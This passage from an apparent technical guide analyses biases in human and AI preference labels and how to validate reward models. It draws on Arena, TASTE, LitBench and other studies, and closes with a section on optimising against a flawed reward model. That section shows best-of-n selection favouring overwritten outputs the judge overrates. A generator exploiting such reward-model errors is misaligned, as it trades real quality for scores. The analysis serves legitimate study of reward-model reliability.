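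Tone also affects preference labels. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, used an AI model to classify the tone of answers on Chatbot Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. A harsh tone is then part of the request, so whether a feature is a confound depends on the question. Headings, for example, are a confound when raters are judging an argument but not when they are judging a page's layout.

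Even combined, surface features leave most of the outcome unexplained. In *chatbot arena analysis*, ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena comparisons from 11 features such as word count, bullet points and hedging, without using the meaning of the text. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Position on the screen and in the sequence

In March 2026, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that users in these sessions favoured the answer on the left.

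A developer can deal with this bias fairly easily because it controls which side each poster appears on. Suppose the left-hand side is worth half a point and the better poster is one point ahead on quality. The better poster will win 82% of the time on the left and 62% of the time on the right. If software assigns the sides at random, the average is 72%, close to the 73% expected with no bias. Position can still decide an individual label when two posters are close in quality, so it helps to show the pair to a second rater with the sides swapped.

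The order in which a rater sees many items can also affect the labels. In experiments that Bodington reviews, tasters who score one wine at a time tend to favour the first. In one experiment, knowledgeable tasters were more prone than novices to favour the first and last wines in a series. Giving each rater the items in a different random order spreads the advantage of these positions across all the items.

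### What raters believe about origin

New Jersey makes wine but has little reputation for it. Ashton (2014), in *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey*, served red wines from New Jersey and California to wine-club members and experienced professionals. When the tasters knew only the wines' colour, neither group enjoyed one state's wines more than the other's. In another study, Ashton told tasters that some of the wines came from New Jersey, but not which. Tasters who believed a wine came from New Jersey rated it lower than those who believed it was Californian, regardless of its actual origin.

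Bodington says these tasters were told each wine's origin, but they had to guess it. This weakens the evidence, because their opinion of a wine could have influenced their guess. Someone who dislikes a wine may guess that it is the one from New Jersey. Masset's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters supplied the information. In each of three experiments, between 24 and 34 people tasted five wines blind and failed to notice that some were identical. Information about ratings, prices or reputation changed what they expected of the wines.

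Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text also affect their ratings. In Porter and Machery's experiment with poems, people who were told that a poem was by AI rated it lower, whether a person or an AI had written it. The experimenters assigned this belief, so it can't have come from disliking the poem.

The usual precaution is to hide the source. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the leaderboard counts only votes that users cast before they learn the models' names. But the source can still influence votes when names are hidden. In the converted chat sessions, Arena also found that models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Users may have recognised the style or just liked an answer that continued in the same voice.

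### Phrases that please at first glance

Some features please a rater for only a few seconds. In the essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", Nostalgebraist complained that R1, a language model DeepSeek released in early 2025, filled its stories with "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases that grab the reader's attention. Scott Alexander discusses the essay in a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten and quotes examples from R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. In one, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". In another, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and coils up under the kitchen table.

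Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, listed habits that several models share. The models pair the abstract with the concrete, as in the jar of laughter. They reuse a few images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and repeatedly write sentences of the form "not this, but that".

Alexander blames preference labels. On this account, the models tried various styles, raters with little training rewarded whatever sounded literary, and the models learned a few easy tricks that impress such readers. Hume similarly warned that florid beauty pleases at first but soon grows tiresome.

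Alexander argues from examples rather than measurements, and supposes that developers trained both models on such labels, but presents no labels and doesn't show that raters preferred the stories with more of these phrases. The models could also have learned the habits by imitating human text. Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer whose teachers drilled pupils to open an essay with a proverb and never to write "walked" when they could write "strode purposefully". Alexander sees a parallel, since the pupils were also trying to impress their markers. But it also means that a lot of human writing had this style before raters compared chatbot answers.

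Alexander concedes that many of R1's phrases make sense and become grating mainly because one appears every three sentences. Preference labels are badly suited to recording this fault, because a rater who compares two stories may enjoy an image of a shadow coming loose, while a regular user sees similar images in story after story. To measure the effect, an experimenter could remove the flourishes from copies of some stories and ask readers to choose between the original and edited versions. Half the readers would choose immediately, and half would choose after reading ten other stories by the same model.

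The showy phrase can also be defended. Alexander doubts that people with refined taste enjoy art more than others do, and reports that Alexander's small daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than Alexander remembers getting from anything. For a customer who wants a single greeting-card verse, quality may mostly mean immediate pleasure. The phrase becomes a confound when the developer wants to know which story is better written and the rater instead reports which one was more immediately impressive.

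### The Arena style correction

Length can't be shuffled like screen position or hidden like a name, because it is part of the output. Arena therefore corrects for it statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + a × length + b × lists + c × headers + d × bold)

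Here σ is the usual Bradley-Terry curve, and "length" is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, this is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The method measures the other features in the same way and rescales all four so their effects are comparable. The regression estimates the coefficients a, b, c and d together with the models' strengths.

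The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer, the estimated effect of length goes up. A model's published score is its strength after the regression accounts for the four features.

The table shows the coefficients that LMSYS reported, first with all four features in the regression and then with length left out.

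| Feature | With length | Without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally strong model. An extra standard deviation of bold text alone would raise the win rate from 50% to only 50.5%. The effect of length is modest in a single comparison but matters in a close ranking. If a model beats its rival 60% of the time and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, its expected win rate after correcting for length is 54%.

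In 2024 the correction lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. When Chen and colleagues added tone and emoji in 2025, length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and close to zero for emoji.

Arena still uses this approach in 2026 and has published the code as *Arena-Rank*. In May 2026 it added terms for the left-hand bias and the same-company bias in converted chat sessions, without reporting the size of either. Arena doesn't apply the style correction everywhere. In August 2025 it returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for ranking models that search the web, because style had different effects there. A developer correcting labels on stories or posters should therefore estimate new coefficients instead of reusing Arena's.

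### When the correction removes quality too

The correction assumes that length has no legitimate connection with quality beyond what the models' strengths already capture. Suppose users care only about completeness, and a complete answer is worth one point more than an incomplete one but is always twice as long. Most models are sometimes complete and sometimes not, so the regression will estimate that doubling the length is worth one point. If one model is always complete and another never is, the complete one rightly wins 73% of the time. After the correction the two appear equal, because the regression has attributed the whole advantage to length.

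The table of coefficients shows a small example of this kind of error. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, because longer answers contain more lists and the coefficient includes part of the effect of length. Similarly, without a measure of completeness, the coefficient for length includes part of the effect of completeness. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better.

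Correcting for bias inside a reward model can cause similar problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made a model's scores less dependent on length. Both also made the model worse at predicting people's choices overall, and more than doubled its failures on requests where raters favoured the longer answer. Some of those raters may have had the bias the methods were meant to remove, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect the removal of that bias rather than worse judgement of quality. The labels alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

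The Arena correction has a further drawback for labels about style, because it is meant to remove style so that the ranking reflects substance. A developer training a model to lay out pages well wants to keep the value of well-placed headings and remove only the appeal of having many. A count of headings can't distinguish the two. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which would be more informative. An experimenter could produce versions of one text with good headings, useless headings and no headings, and assign them to raters at random.

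### Apple's comparison of four ways of asking

A developer can also reduce confounds by giving raters a different task. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, had 21 professional designers at Apple respond to AI-generated app screens in four ways, for ten and a half minutes each:

- Ranking. The designer chose the better of two screens or, if both were poor, the better starting point for repairs.
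- Commenting. The designer wrote a list of criticisms of one screen, and an AI model changed the screen to address them.
- Sketching. The designer drew boxes or points on the screen and attached a comment to each, and an AI model again made the changes.
- Revising. The designer edited the screen directly in design software.

Each method produces pairs for training. In a ranking pair, both screens come from the generator. In the other pairs, the original screen counts as the loser and the changed one as the winner. Six members of the research team then chose the better screen in each of a sample of pairs, without knowing which one the designer had preferred or which method had produced the pair.

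| Method | Responses collected | Judges chose the same screen as the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Commenting | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketching | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revising | 64 | 76.1% |

Ranking was the fastest method: designers ranked about five pairs a minute but needed nearly three and a half minutes for a revision. However, the judges agreed with the rankings no more often than chance. If that figure is right, collecting more rankings of this kind would not show which screens the judges think are better.

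The comparison favors revision. A revision pair sets a screen against a version that a professional has just spent several minutes improving, so the judges should find it easier to agree. The ranking pairs were unusually hard, because software had discarded the worst 24 of every 32 generated screens. The designers in *DesignPref* agreed with one another on 62.4% of their pairs. Wu and colleagues' judges made 695 choices, and if these were spread evenly over the four methods, each percentage could be off by about seven points either way. The gap between ranking and revising is much too large to be chance, but the gap between commenting and sketching could be.

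The judges were also the researchers, who had a stake in the result and worked at the same company as the designers. Hiding the method from the judges limits deliberate favouritism but not shared taste. Even in this favourable comparison, they preferred the unrevised screen about a quarter of the time.

There are still good reasons to expect better labels from revisions. Two screens from a generator may differ in colour, wording, spacing and many other ways, any of which could sway a rater. A screen and its revision differ only in the few things the designer changed, so the label is tied to those changes. Comparing each revision with its original also avoids some disagreements. If a checkout page makes the total price hard to find, one designer may put the price in a strong colour and another may move it into an empty space. They might disagree about which version is better, but both versions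 can be better than the original.

Revisions could also introduce a confound, because if designers nearly always enlarge the text, a reward model may learn to favor larger text even when it is too large. When an AI model had to carry out designers' comments, some were general remarks such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy", which the model may have been unable to act on. When designers sketched, they made more comments per screen, and the comments were shorter and more specific, such as a request to make one piece of text larger.

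Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to improve the model that had generated the screens. In 405 blind comparisons, the version trained on sketches did best, the version trained on revisions also beat the original generator, and the version trained on rankings did worst. Wu and colleagues think sketching did better than revising because it had produced nearly three times as many examples. But the same six researchers judged these comparisons, with only about 27 for each pair of models, and a generator trained with feedback they agreed with would naturally produce screens they liked. Independent designers, or people trying to use the screens, would provide a better test.

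### Separate criteria and rubrics

Raters can also judge several aspects of an output before they choose. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) randomly divided 200 pairs of texts into two groups. For one group, three raters chose the better text directly. For the other, they first scored each text on expressiveness, readability, richness of content, logic and how well it met the request, and then made an overall choice. Raters agreed more on the separate criteria than on a direct overall choice, and scoring the criteria first also increased agreement on the overall choice.

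This doesn't show that the choices were better, because a checklist can raise agreement just by giving raters the same things to think about, even if the list is a poor one. The criterion "richness of content" may even lead raters to reward length. Separate criteria don't always raise agreement, either. In *TASTE*, designers agreed less about colour harmony than about which image they preferred overall.

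A rubric goes further and replaces the choice with points for specific features. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a list of questions for jurors. For each task, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 different instructions to produce drafts at three levels of quality, so the intended order didn't depend on either method. Practising lawyers scored drafts against a detailed rubric or chose between two of them. Choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores, and took less than half as long.

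Individual choices were therefore quite unreliable, but when Yang and colleagues combined all the choices on a task into a ranking, its correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908. The average for rubric scores was only 0.150.

Length could be a confound in this experiment too. If the instructions for better drafts also led to longer ones, a mild preference for longer drafts could explain some of the lawyers' success. A fair comparison of the two methods needs pairs in which the better draft is often the shorter one.

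Pairwise choice did well here and badly at Apple, but the results are compatible because the legal drafts were designed to differ in quality, while Apple's screens were closely matched. Apple also didn't test rubrics. Beyond what either figure measures, rubrics show where a draft gained or lost points, so a developer can check whether the lawyer was right about a missing deadline. But a rubric can miss qualities its author didn't think to list, and in prose and design those may be what the developer most wants to learn about.

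### Time, reasons and the option of no preference

The designers at Apple spent about 12 seconds on each ranking and more than three minutes on each revision, so revising may have worked better partly because they looked longer. Wu and colleagues could have tested this by having some designers study each ranking pair for three minutes. Extra time should help most with showy phrases and crowded pages, whose faults take a while to notice. But time alone isn't enough, since the lawyers spent more than twice as long on rubrics and did worse.

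Written reasons can reveal some confounds. A rater who keeps explaining that the winner is "more detailed" may be rewarding length, and a developer can check whether the extra detail was useful. Reasons also supply claims that someone can test, such as the claim in Hume's story that the wine tasted of leather. But people often don't know why they prefer something, and a rater who chose a poster because it was on the left is unlikely to say so. A sensible reason therefore doesn't prove that the choice was unbiased.

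Allowing raters to say they have no preference could remove many of the labels that confounds affect most. Suppose length is worth half a point to a rater. If two stories are equally good, the longer one will win 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the shorter story is three points better, it will still win 92% of the time, compared with 95% if length had no effect. Confounds therefore distort labels most on close pairs, where an honest rater might prefer not to choose.

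A tie option works only if raters use it properly. Someone in a hurry can mark every difficult pair as a tie, and someone drawn to the longer story may not feel indifferent, since the pull of length feels like a real preference. Developers also differ in what they do with ties. When Arena converts chat sessions into comparisons, it discards cases where the user skips the vote. Scale AI lets users choose "both good" or "both bad", which gives information that an ordinary preference label lacks. But its ranking formula counts either choice as half a win for each side, so two excellent responses affect the scores in the same way as two terrible ones.

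## Accuracy of a reward model on held-out labels

Developers usually validate a reward model on labelled pairs set aside before training. The trained model scores both outputs in each pair, and its held-out accuracy is the share of pairs in which the output the rater chose gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%.

An accuracy of 65% can be excellent or poor, depending on how many of the labels are wrong. Suppose raters all know which poster is better but misclick on 35% of pairs. A model that always identifies the better poster will match only 65% of their labels, and no model can beat that except by luck. If the raters never misclick, a model with 65% accuracy is wrong on 35% of pairs. To interpret the number, a developer needs to know how well a person or a perfect predictor would do on the same labels. Researchers usually call this reference a ceiling.

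### The ceiling in TASTE

Zhu and colleagues report that their five-designer panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. They give 74.1% as the ceiling for a model and describe it as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the size of the majority by five, so a 3–2 split gives 60%. This compares each of the three designers in the majority with a majority that includes their own vote.

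The calculation changes if each designer is compared only with the other four. On a 3–2 split, each of the three designers in the majority is compared with four who are split 2–2, which counts as half a match. Each of the two in the minority is compared with four who favor the other image 3–1, which counts as no match. The five designers score 1.5 matches in total, or 30%.

| Split | Share of pairs | Paper's formula | Each designer against the other four |
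|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| Average | | 74.1% | 60.2% |
| Average for random clicks | | 68.8% | 50% |

The bottom row shows which formula to trust, because five people clicking at random can't predict each other's choices, so their accuracy should be 50%. Zhu and colleagues give a second ceiling of 76.7%, for a model that is right on every 5–0 and 4–1 pair and guesses on the rest. Random clicks would also produce 68.8% under that formula.

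### TASTE's models against the corrected figure

The best model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices was 61.1% accurate. They describe this as about 13 points below a single designer's accuracy, but the corrected figure for a single designer is 60.2%, which is about the same as the model's.

The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the model has to match the majority of all five designers, which is steadier than the majority of four. The last column below estimates how often a sixth designer would match the panel. It assumes that the share of designers who would prefer a given image follows a beta distribution across pairs, which fits the observed splits closely.

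| Split | Trained model | Paper's ceiling | Estimate for a sixth designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 65.3% | 100% | 74% |
| 4–1 | 60.0% | 80% | 64% |
| 3–2 | 60.2% | 60% | 55% |
| All pairs | 61.1% | 74.1% | 61% |

The overall figures match, but the model does worse than a designer would on the clear pairs and better on the close ones. On the same assumption, a perfect predictor, one that always picked the option most designers prefer, would match about 95% of unanimous verdicts but only about 63% of 3–2 majorities. The model is therefore close to the best possible result on the 3–2 pairs and far from it on the unanimous ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it learned a more confident rule that sometimes overshoots. Luck seems at least as likely, since they tried several versions and this one did best on the validation pairs. Testing the model on a fresh set of pairs would show which explanation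 is right.

A model can exceed a single designer's accuracy, even though that figure is called a "ceiling". The best possible predictor would match the panel on about three quarters of all pairs. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) treats the equivalent figure as a minimum. Its reward models predicted scientists' judgements of novelty, feasibility and probability on 62% to 69% of held-out pairs, while human reviewers agreed with one another 61.0% of the time. A model can outperform a second reviewer because its judgements don't vary from day to day, which is also why Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they were modelled on.

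Zhu and colleagues also tested nine existing systems that had not been trained on TASTE. These systems matched the panel's majority on 49.9% to 54.3% of pairs. The best one had been trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI-generated images, mostly photographic in style. Its gain over guessing is less than a fifth of a designer's if the designer's accuracy is taken to be the paper's ceiling, and nearly two fifths if it is taken to be the estimate of 61%, which is still weak.

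The paper's appendix explains part of the weakness. Six of the nine systems were general vision-language models, which saw each pair twice with the images swapped. Depending on the model, 44% to 87% of verdicts followed the image's position instead of its content. Each of these counted as half a match, the average it would earn if the images were placed at random. On the remaining pairs, the models agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. The designers read a full brief, but the three specialised scorers received at most its opening paragraph, which described the purpose and audience. One of them, which takes no text, scored only 41% on whether an image contained the requested words.

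### LitBench and Reddit upvotes

Reported accuracy on prose ranges from about 50% to above 80%, and much of the variation comes from the source of the labels.

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and others upvote them. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Raw vote counts favour stories posted early, so a pair qualifies only if the winner was posted later than the loser. Each story needs at least ten upvotes, and the gap in upvotes must be at least 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the pairs that passed these filters, so Fein and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

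These steps made a large difference. Small reward models trained without the timing rule levelled off at about 65% accuracy on the test pairs. Those trained without the length correction levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. With both filters, the best trained models reached 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge without special training, reached 73%. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from later, so a model couldn't score well by memorizing the training stories.

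LitBench has no measure of how accurately people can predict its labels, and an unknown share of the labels is due to chance. A story with 14 upvotes can be labelled better than one with 10, but if two equally popular stories shared 24 votes, they would split at least that unevenly 54% of the time. Many losing stories have close to the minimum of ten votes. An accuracy of 78% could therefore be near the highest achievable, or well below it if most of the vote gaps are wide.

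High accuracy on LitBench shows that a model can predict which of two stories will be more popular on this Reddit forum. Fein and colleagues asked the AI judges to make that prediction in three of the six instructions they tried. They note that people upvote for social reasons as well as literary ones, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. When they read 50 of the pairs, they found that the more popular story often had a twist or a good joke. A model trained on these labels will presumably give higher scores to stories with either, whether or not the story needs it.

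### The Writing Quality Benchmark

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgements. They trained reward models on separate labels from 1,000 paragraphs that an AI wrote and a professional writer then edited. The edited version is labelled as preferred, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10.

Their best reward model has an accuracy of 74.3%, the unweighted average of its results on the five parts. The table compares it with Pangram, an AI-text detector that isn't designed to measure quality.

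| Part | Judgements | Where the label comes from | Reward model | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | Assumption that a celebrated author beats an AI imitation | 99.8% | 100% |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | Rankings by three experts | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP | 1,206 | Rankings by three professional writers | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | 300 | Assumption that a celebrated author beats a student's imitation | 67.3% | 47.3% |
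| LM Arena | 1,959 | Votes by chatbot users | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | | | 74.3% | 65.0% |

Nobody compared the two texts in Synthetic Mirror or Style Mimic, which together supply 30% of the judgements, so the labels rest on the authors' reputations. Most readers would probably agree that Alice Munro writes better than GPT-4o's imitation of her, but a judge can score almost perfectly on such pairs just by recognising machine prose, which current models can do, as *Frontier models need only one text* shows. A judge that recognises machine prose can also score badly by preferring it, as GPT-4o evidently did when it chose the celebrated author only 7.5% of the time.

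Without Synthetic Mirror, the reward model's average falls to 67.9%. Its results on LAMP and Art or Artifice are the best evidence that it has learned something about quality, because experts ranked those texts and the model clearly beat the detector. But its training paragraphs also came from LAMP, so that result is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of writing. Art or Artifice is small, with 12 story prompts and 72 distinct pairs, each counted in both orders.

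On chatbot users' votes, the model did no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 matched 59.6% of the votes, so they contain some pattern, and noise may not fully explain the model's low score. Professional editors and chatbot users may also want different things, as the trained and general readers did in the fifty-author experiment. If so, the low score is not a defect in a model meant to reflect editors' standards. Averaging accuracy across the two kinds of label hides the choice of whose preferences the model should match.

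An expert edit ties the label to a few specific changes, which gives it the same advantage over a vote that the Apple designers' revisions had over rankings. But it shows only that one professional thought the changes were an improvement. A model trained entirely on edited AI paragraphs also learns little about differences between good human writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge this, and for one analysis they added 180 passages by published writers. They gave every passage by an award-winning author a 10 and every passage by a published student a 7.5, so the training labels in that analysis reflect reputation, as the test already did.

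### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how reward models perform when neither text contains an obvious error. Twenty AI models wrote responses to prompts in eight genres, and software removed responses with serious grammatical or factual faults. Trained annotators scored each remaining response from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point and the responses did not differ greatly in length. The benchmark contains 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

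Four ordinary reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% accuracy. Reward models that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65% across both languages. The widely quoted figure of 81.8% is one reasoning model's score in one language. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and two other reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%. General chatbots acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and reasoning gave them no consistent advantage, so the successful model's training may matter more than its reasoning.

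The average for ordinary models is also unreliable. One of the four was built to judge mathematics, and its English results are identical to those of an unrelated model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

The pairs are also less closely matched in length than the design suggests. In English, the lengths of the winning responses have a standard deviation of 1,802, against 593 for the losing ones, so the differences in length within pairs must have a standard deviation of at least 1,200, however the responses are paired. A judge could improve its accuracy by favouring unusually long or short responses, which win more often.

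These labels show agreement with a rubric. The annotators had eight hours of training, including group discussion of disagreements, so they had learned a common standard, but the benchmark can't show whether that standard is good. The two-out-of-three rule protects against noise less than it seems to, because about 63% of pairs would pass it if annotators gave scores at random, though the minimum gap would remove some of those. The benchmark doesn't include the accuracy of a new annotator on the finished pairs. If that were 60%, a reward model at 53% would look much less like a failure.

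### Documents with the same words

The most direct way to stop content from affecting a label about layout is to keep the content the same. In *DOCREWARD*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted the text from well-formatted Word documents and had AI models lay it out again from scratch, so every pair in their data has identical words in different designs.

Human experts ranked the document versions used for testing, which gave 1,443 pairs. The kappa between experts was 0.834, which means two experts agree on about 92% of pairs if each document in a pair is equally likely to win. The trained model, DocReward, matched the experts on 82.3% of pairs, and GPT-5 matched them on 68.9% when it saw both documents together. DocReward was therefore well ahead of GPT-5 but still about 10 percentage points below the agreement between two experts.

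The experts agreed with each other far more than the designers in *TASTE* did, probably because their task was easier. They judged whether headings, margins and spacing looked professional, and some of the AI versions must have looked plainly broken. A high score on these pairs doesn't show that DocReward could pick the better of two polished brochures.

The labels for DocReward's 117,000 training pairs came from a different source than the test labels. If a pair included the original document, the original was automatically labeled the winner, because a check of 100 samples had found the AI versions inferior. If both versions were AI-generated, another AI model chose the one closer to the original, and its choices matched those of human experts on 92.5% of 120 pairs. Both methods favor resemblance to the original, so DocReward may undervalue a good layout that departs from it. Because the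 original always wins, DocReward could also learn to favor features that mark a file as human-made. Separate accuracy figures for test pairs without an original would show how much this matters.

### New raters, generators and cultures

Held-out pairs normally come from the same raters and generators as the training pairs, so a reward model that reproduces a bias in the training labels is marked correct. Testing the model on labels from a different source can expose the bias.

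Fein and colleagues ran such a test for LitBench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they chose the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41% of the time. Some of what the model learned from Reddit therefore carried over to new readers and AI-written stories. But the effect is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, and 57% is well below the model's 78% accuracy on Reddit's own pairs.

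Existing reward models often lose more accuracy than that. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested one that scores 93% on RewardBench, a general test that rewards following instructions and avoiding errors. It scored 60.5% on their writing benchmark, mostly because of its results on pairs of human and AI text. The best public reward models were also close to chance on the scientists' judgements.

A test on a new genre or culture needs enough pairs to give a reliable result. Ying and colleagues describe "catastrophic" failures, such as a model that was right on only 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs. Almost all the percentages they report for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so the model appears to have judged two of eleven pairs correctly. A model that guessed at random would score that low about 3% of the time, and with this many models and genres, several such results are likely by chance.

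The new raters should also be people. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that 18 models selected as most important in web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picks 14. Two readers share about four of their picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share nearly nine. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Gehrmann found the same pattern when models checked whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Two models agreed on 89% of cases, compared with 73% for human raters. Neither task involved judging beauty, but both results show why a second AI judge's approval is weak evidence for a reward model.

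### Scores that should move and scores that shouldn't

A developer can also test a reward model without new preference labels by changing an output in a way that has a known effect on quality. Some changes should barely affect the score, such as replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones in a story, giving a minor character another name of the same length, or saving a poster in a different file format. If such a change moves the score by as much as the usual gap between two competing outputs, trivial details will often determine which output the model scores higher.

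*TASTE* ran a test of this kind by swapping the two images, and most of the vision-language models did badly. Passing the test is not enough to show that a model is accurate. Among three sizes of the Qwen model, the share of verdicts that followed position fell from 78% in the smallest to 46% in the largest, but accuracy stayed at about 53%. The best trained model on *TASTE* needs the same test, because it examines both images together and its design doesn't guarantee that swapping them reverses the verdict.

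Other changes should lower the score. A developer can add the same kinds of flaws to a story that are used to test raters, and check that the score falls further as the damage increases. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran this test in the opposite direction. They started with unedited AI paragraphs and applied, one at a time, the edits professionals had made to improve them, about eight per paragraph. The median score rose by 0.2 points with each edit, although the model had been trained only on paragraphs with all of the edits or none.

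That is good evidence that the model responds to small changes, but weaker evidence that it responds to improvement. It learned from the same group of editors, so it may only be detecting their habits, such as cutting ornamental phrases. As with planted flaws, the test also needs harmless edits of the same size, and some edits in which added ornament improves the passage. If the score rises for every cut, the model has learned to reward cutting whether or not it improves the passage.

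### Calibration on contested pairs

Accuracy counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. A calibrated model also predicts how strong the preference is, so when it gives an output an 80% chance of winning, raters choose that output about 80% of the time. If designers split almost evenly on a pair, its prediction should be close to 50%. A very confident prediction on that pair overstates how much the raters agree, even if it picks the winner.

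Chakrabarty and colleagues asked nine professional writers to rank drafts and revisions, then compared the rankings with the reward model's scores. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer can use the score gap to decide when to trust the model, and send pairs with a small gap to a person.

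More recent judges also have difficulty with close pairs. *BlenderWorld* (October 2026) tests AI systems that build 3D scenes from real-world references. Three people compared each of 150 pairs of results, and AI judges including GPT-5.6-terra scored the same pairs. Where the average scores were within ten points, three AI judges matched the human majority on 69%, 59% and 56% of pairs. Each percentage is based on 70 pairs, so it could be off by about twelve points, and failing to predict a tie also counted as a mismatch.

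*UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% accuracy on LitBench for a reward model that reasons before choosing, slightly above the original 78%. *EnGRICH* (2026) runs every LitBench pair in both orders, which removes any benefit from favouring the first story. Neither method shows how many of the remaining errors are on pairs that would also divide readers. Measuring that would require several people to read the same two stories, and Reddit's vote totals don't record who read both.

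## What happens when a model is trained to please the reward model

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from a generator not yet trained against that model. Training then moves the generator towards the outputs that score highest, some because they are excellent and others because the reward model badly overrates them. A mistake about one story in a thousand hardly affects accuracy on ordinary pairs, but it can determine what a heavily optimised generator writes.

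### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection. The generator writes n answers to a request, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The generator doesn't change, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

Suppose the quality of a generator's stories follows a bell curve, with 0 for the average story and 1 for a story one standard deviation better. The reward model gives almost every story a score equal to its true quality. The exceptions are the one story in a thousand with a striking image in every sentence. These overwritten stories have a true quality of −3, but the reward model gives them 10. It still ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, because only about one pair in 500 includes such a story.

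| Stories written per request | Chance that an overwritten story wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −3.0 |

Choosing from 100 stories works well, but choosing from 1,000 is overoptimisation. The score more than doubles, but the result is worse, on average, than the first story the generator writes.

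Another reward model has large random errors, which vary from story to story as much as quality does. It is right on only 75% of pairs. But its errors are no more likely to raise the score of a bad story than of a good one, so the story it scores highest out of 1,000 has an average quality of 2.3. For a developer who selects from 1,000 candidates, the model with 75% accuracy is far better than the one with 99.8%.

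The LessWrong post *on slop 1* describes a small real case in which a language model rewrote a paragraph many times and a model judge picked the version it rated best, which turned out worse than the original. In a blind comparison of human text with model rewrites, the author preferred the human text 90% of the time and the judge preferred it 5% of the time. Choosing the version with the lowest score would not fix this, because that version could simply be broken. This is one person's taste, but it shows how choosing among more versions of a text can make it worse when the judge has a consistent bias.

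### The measured curve

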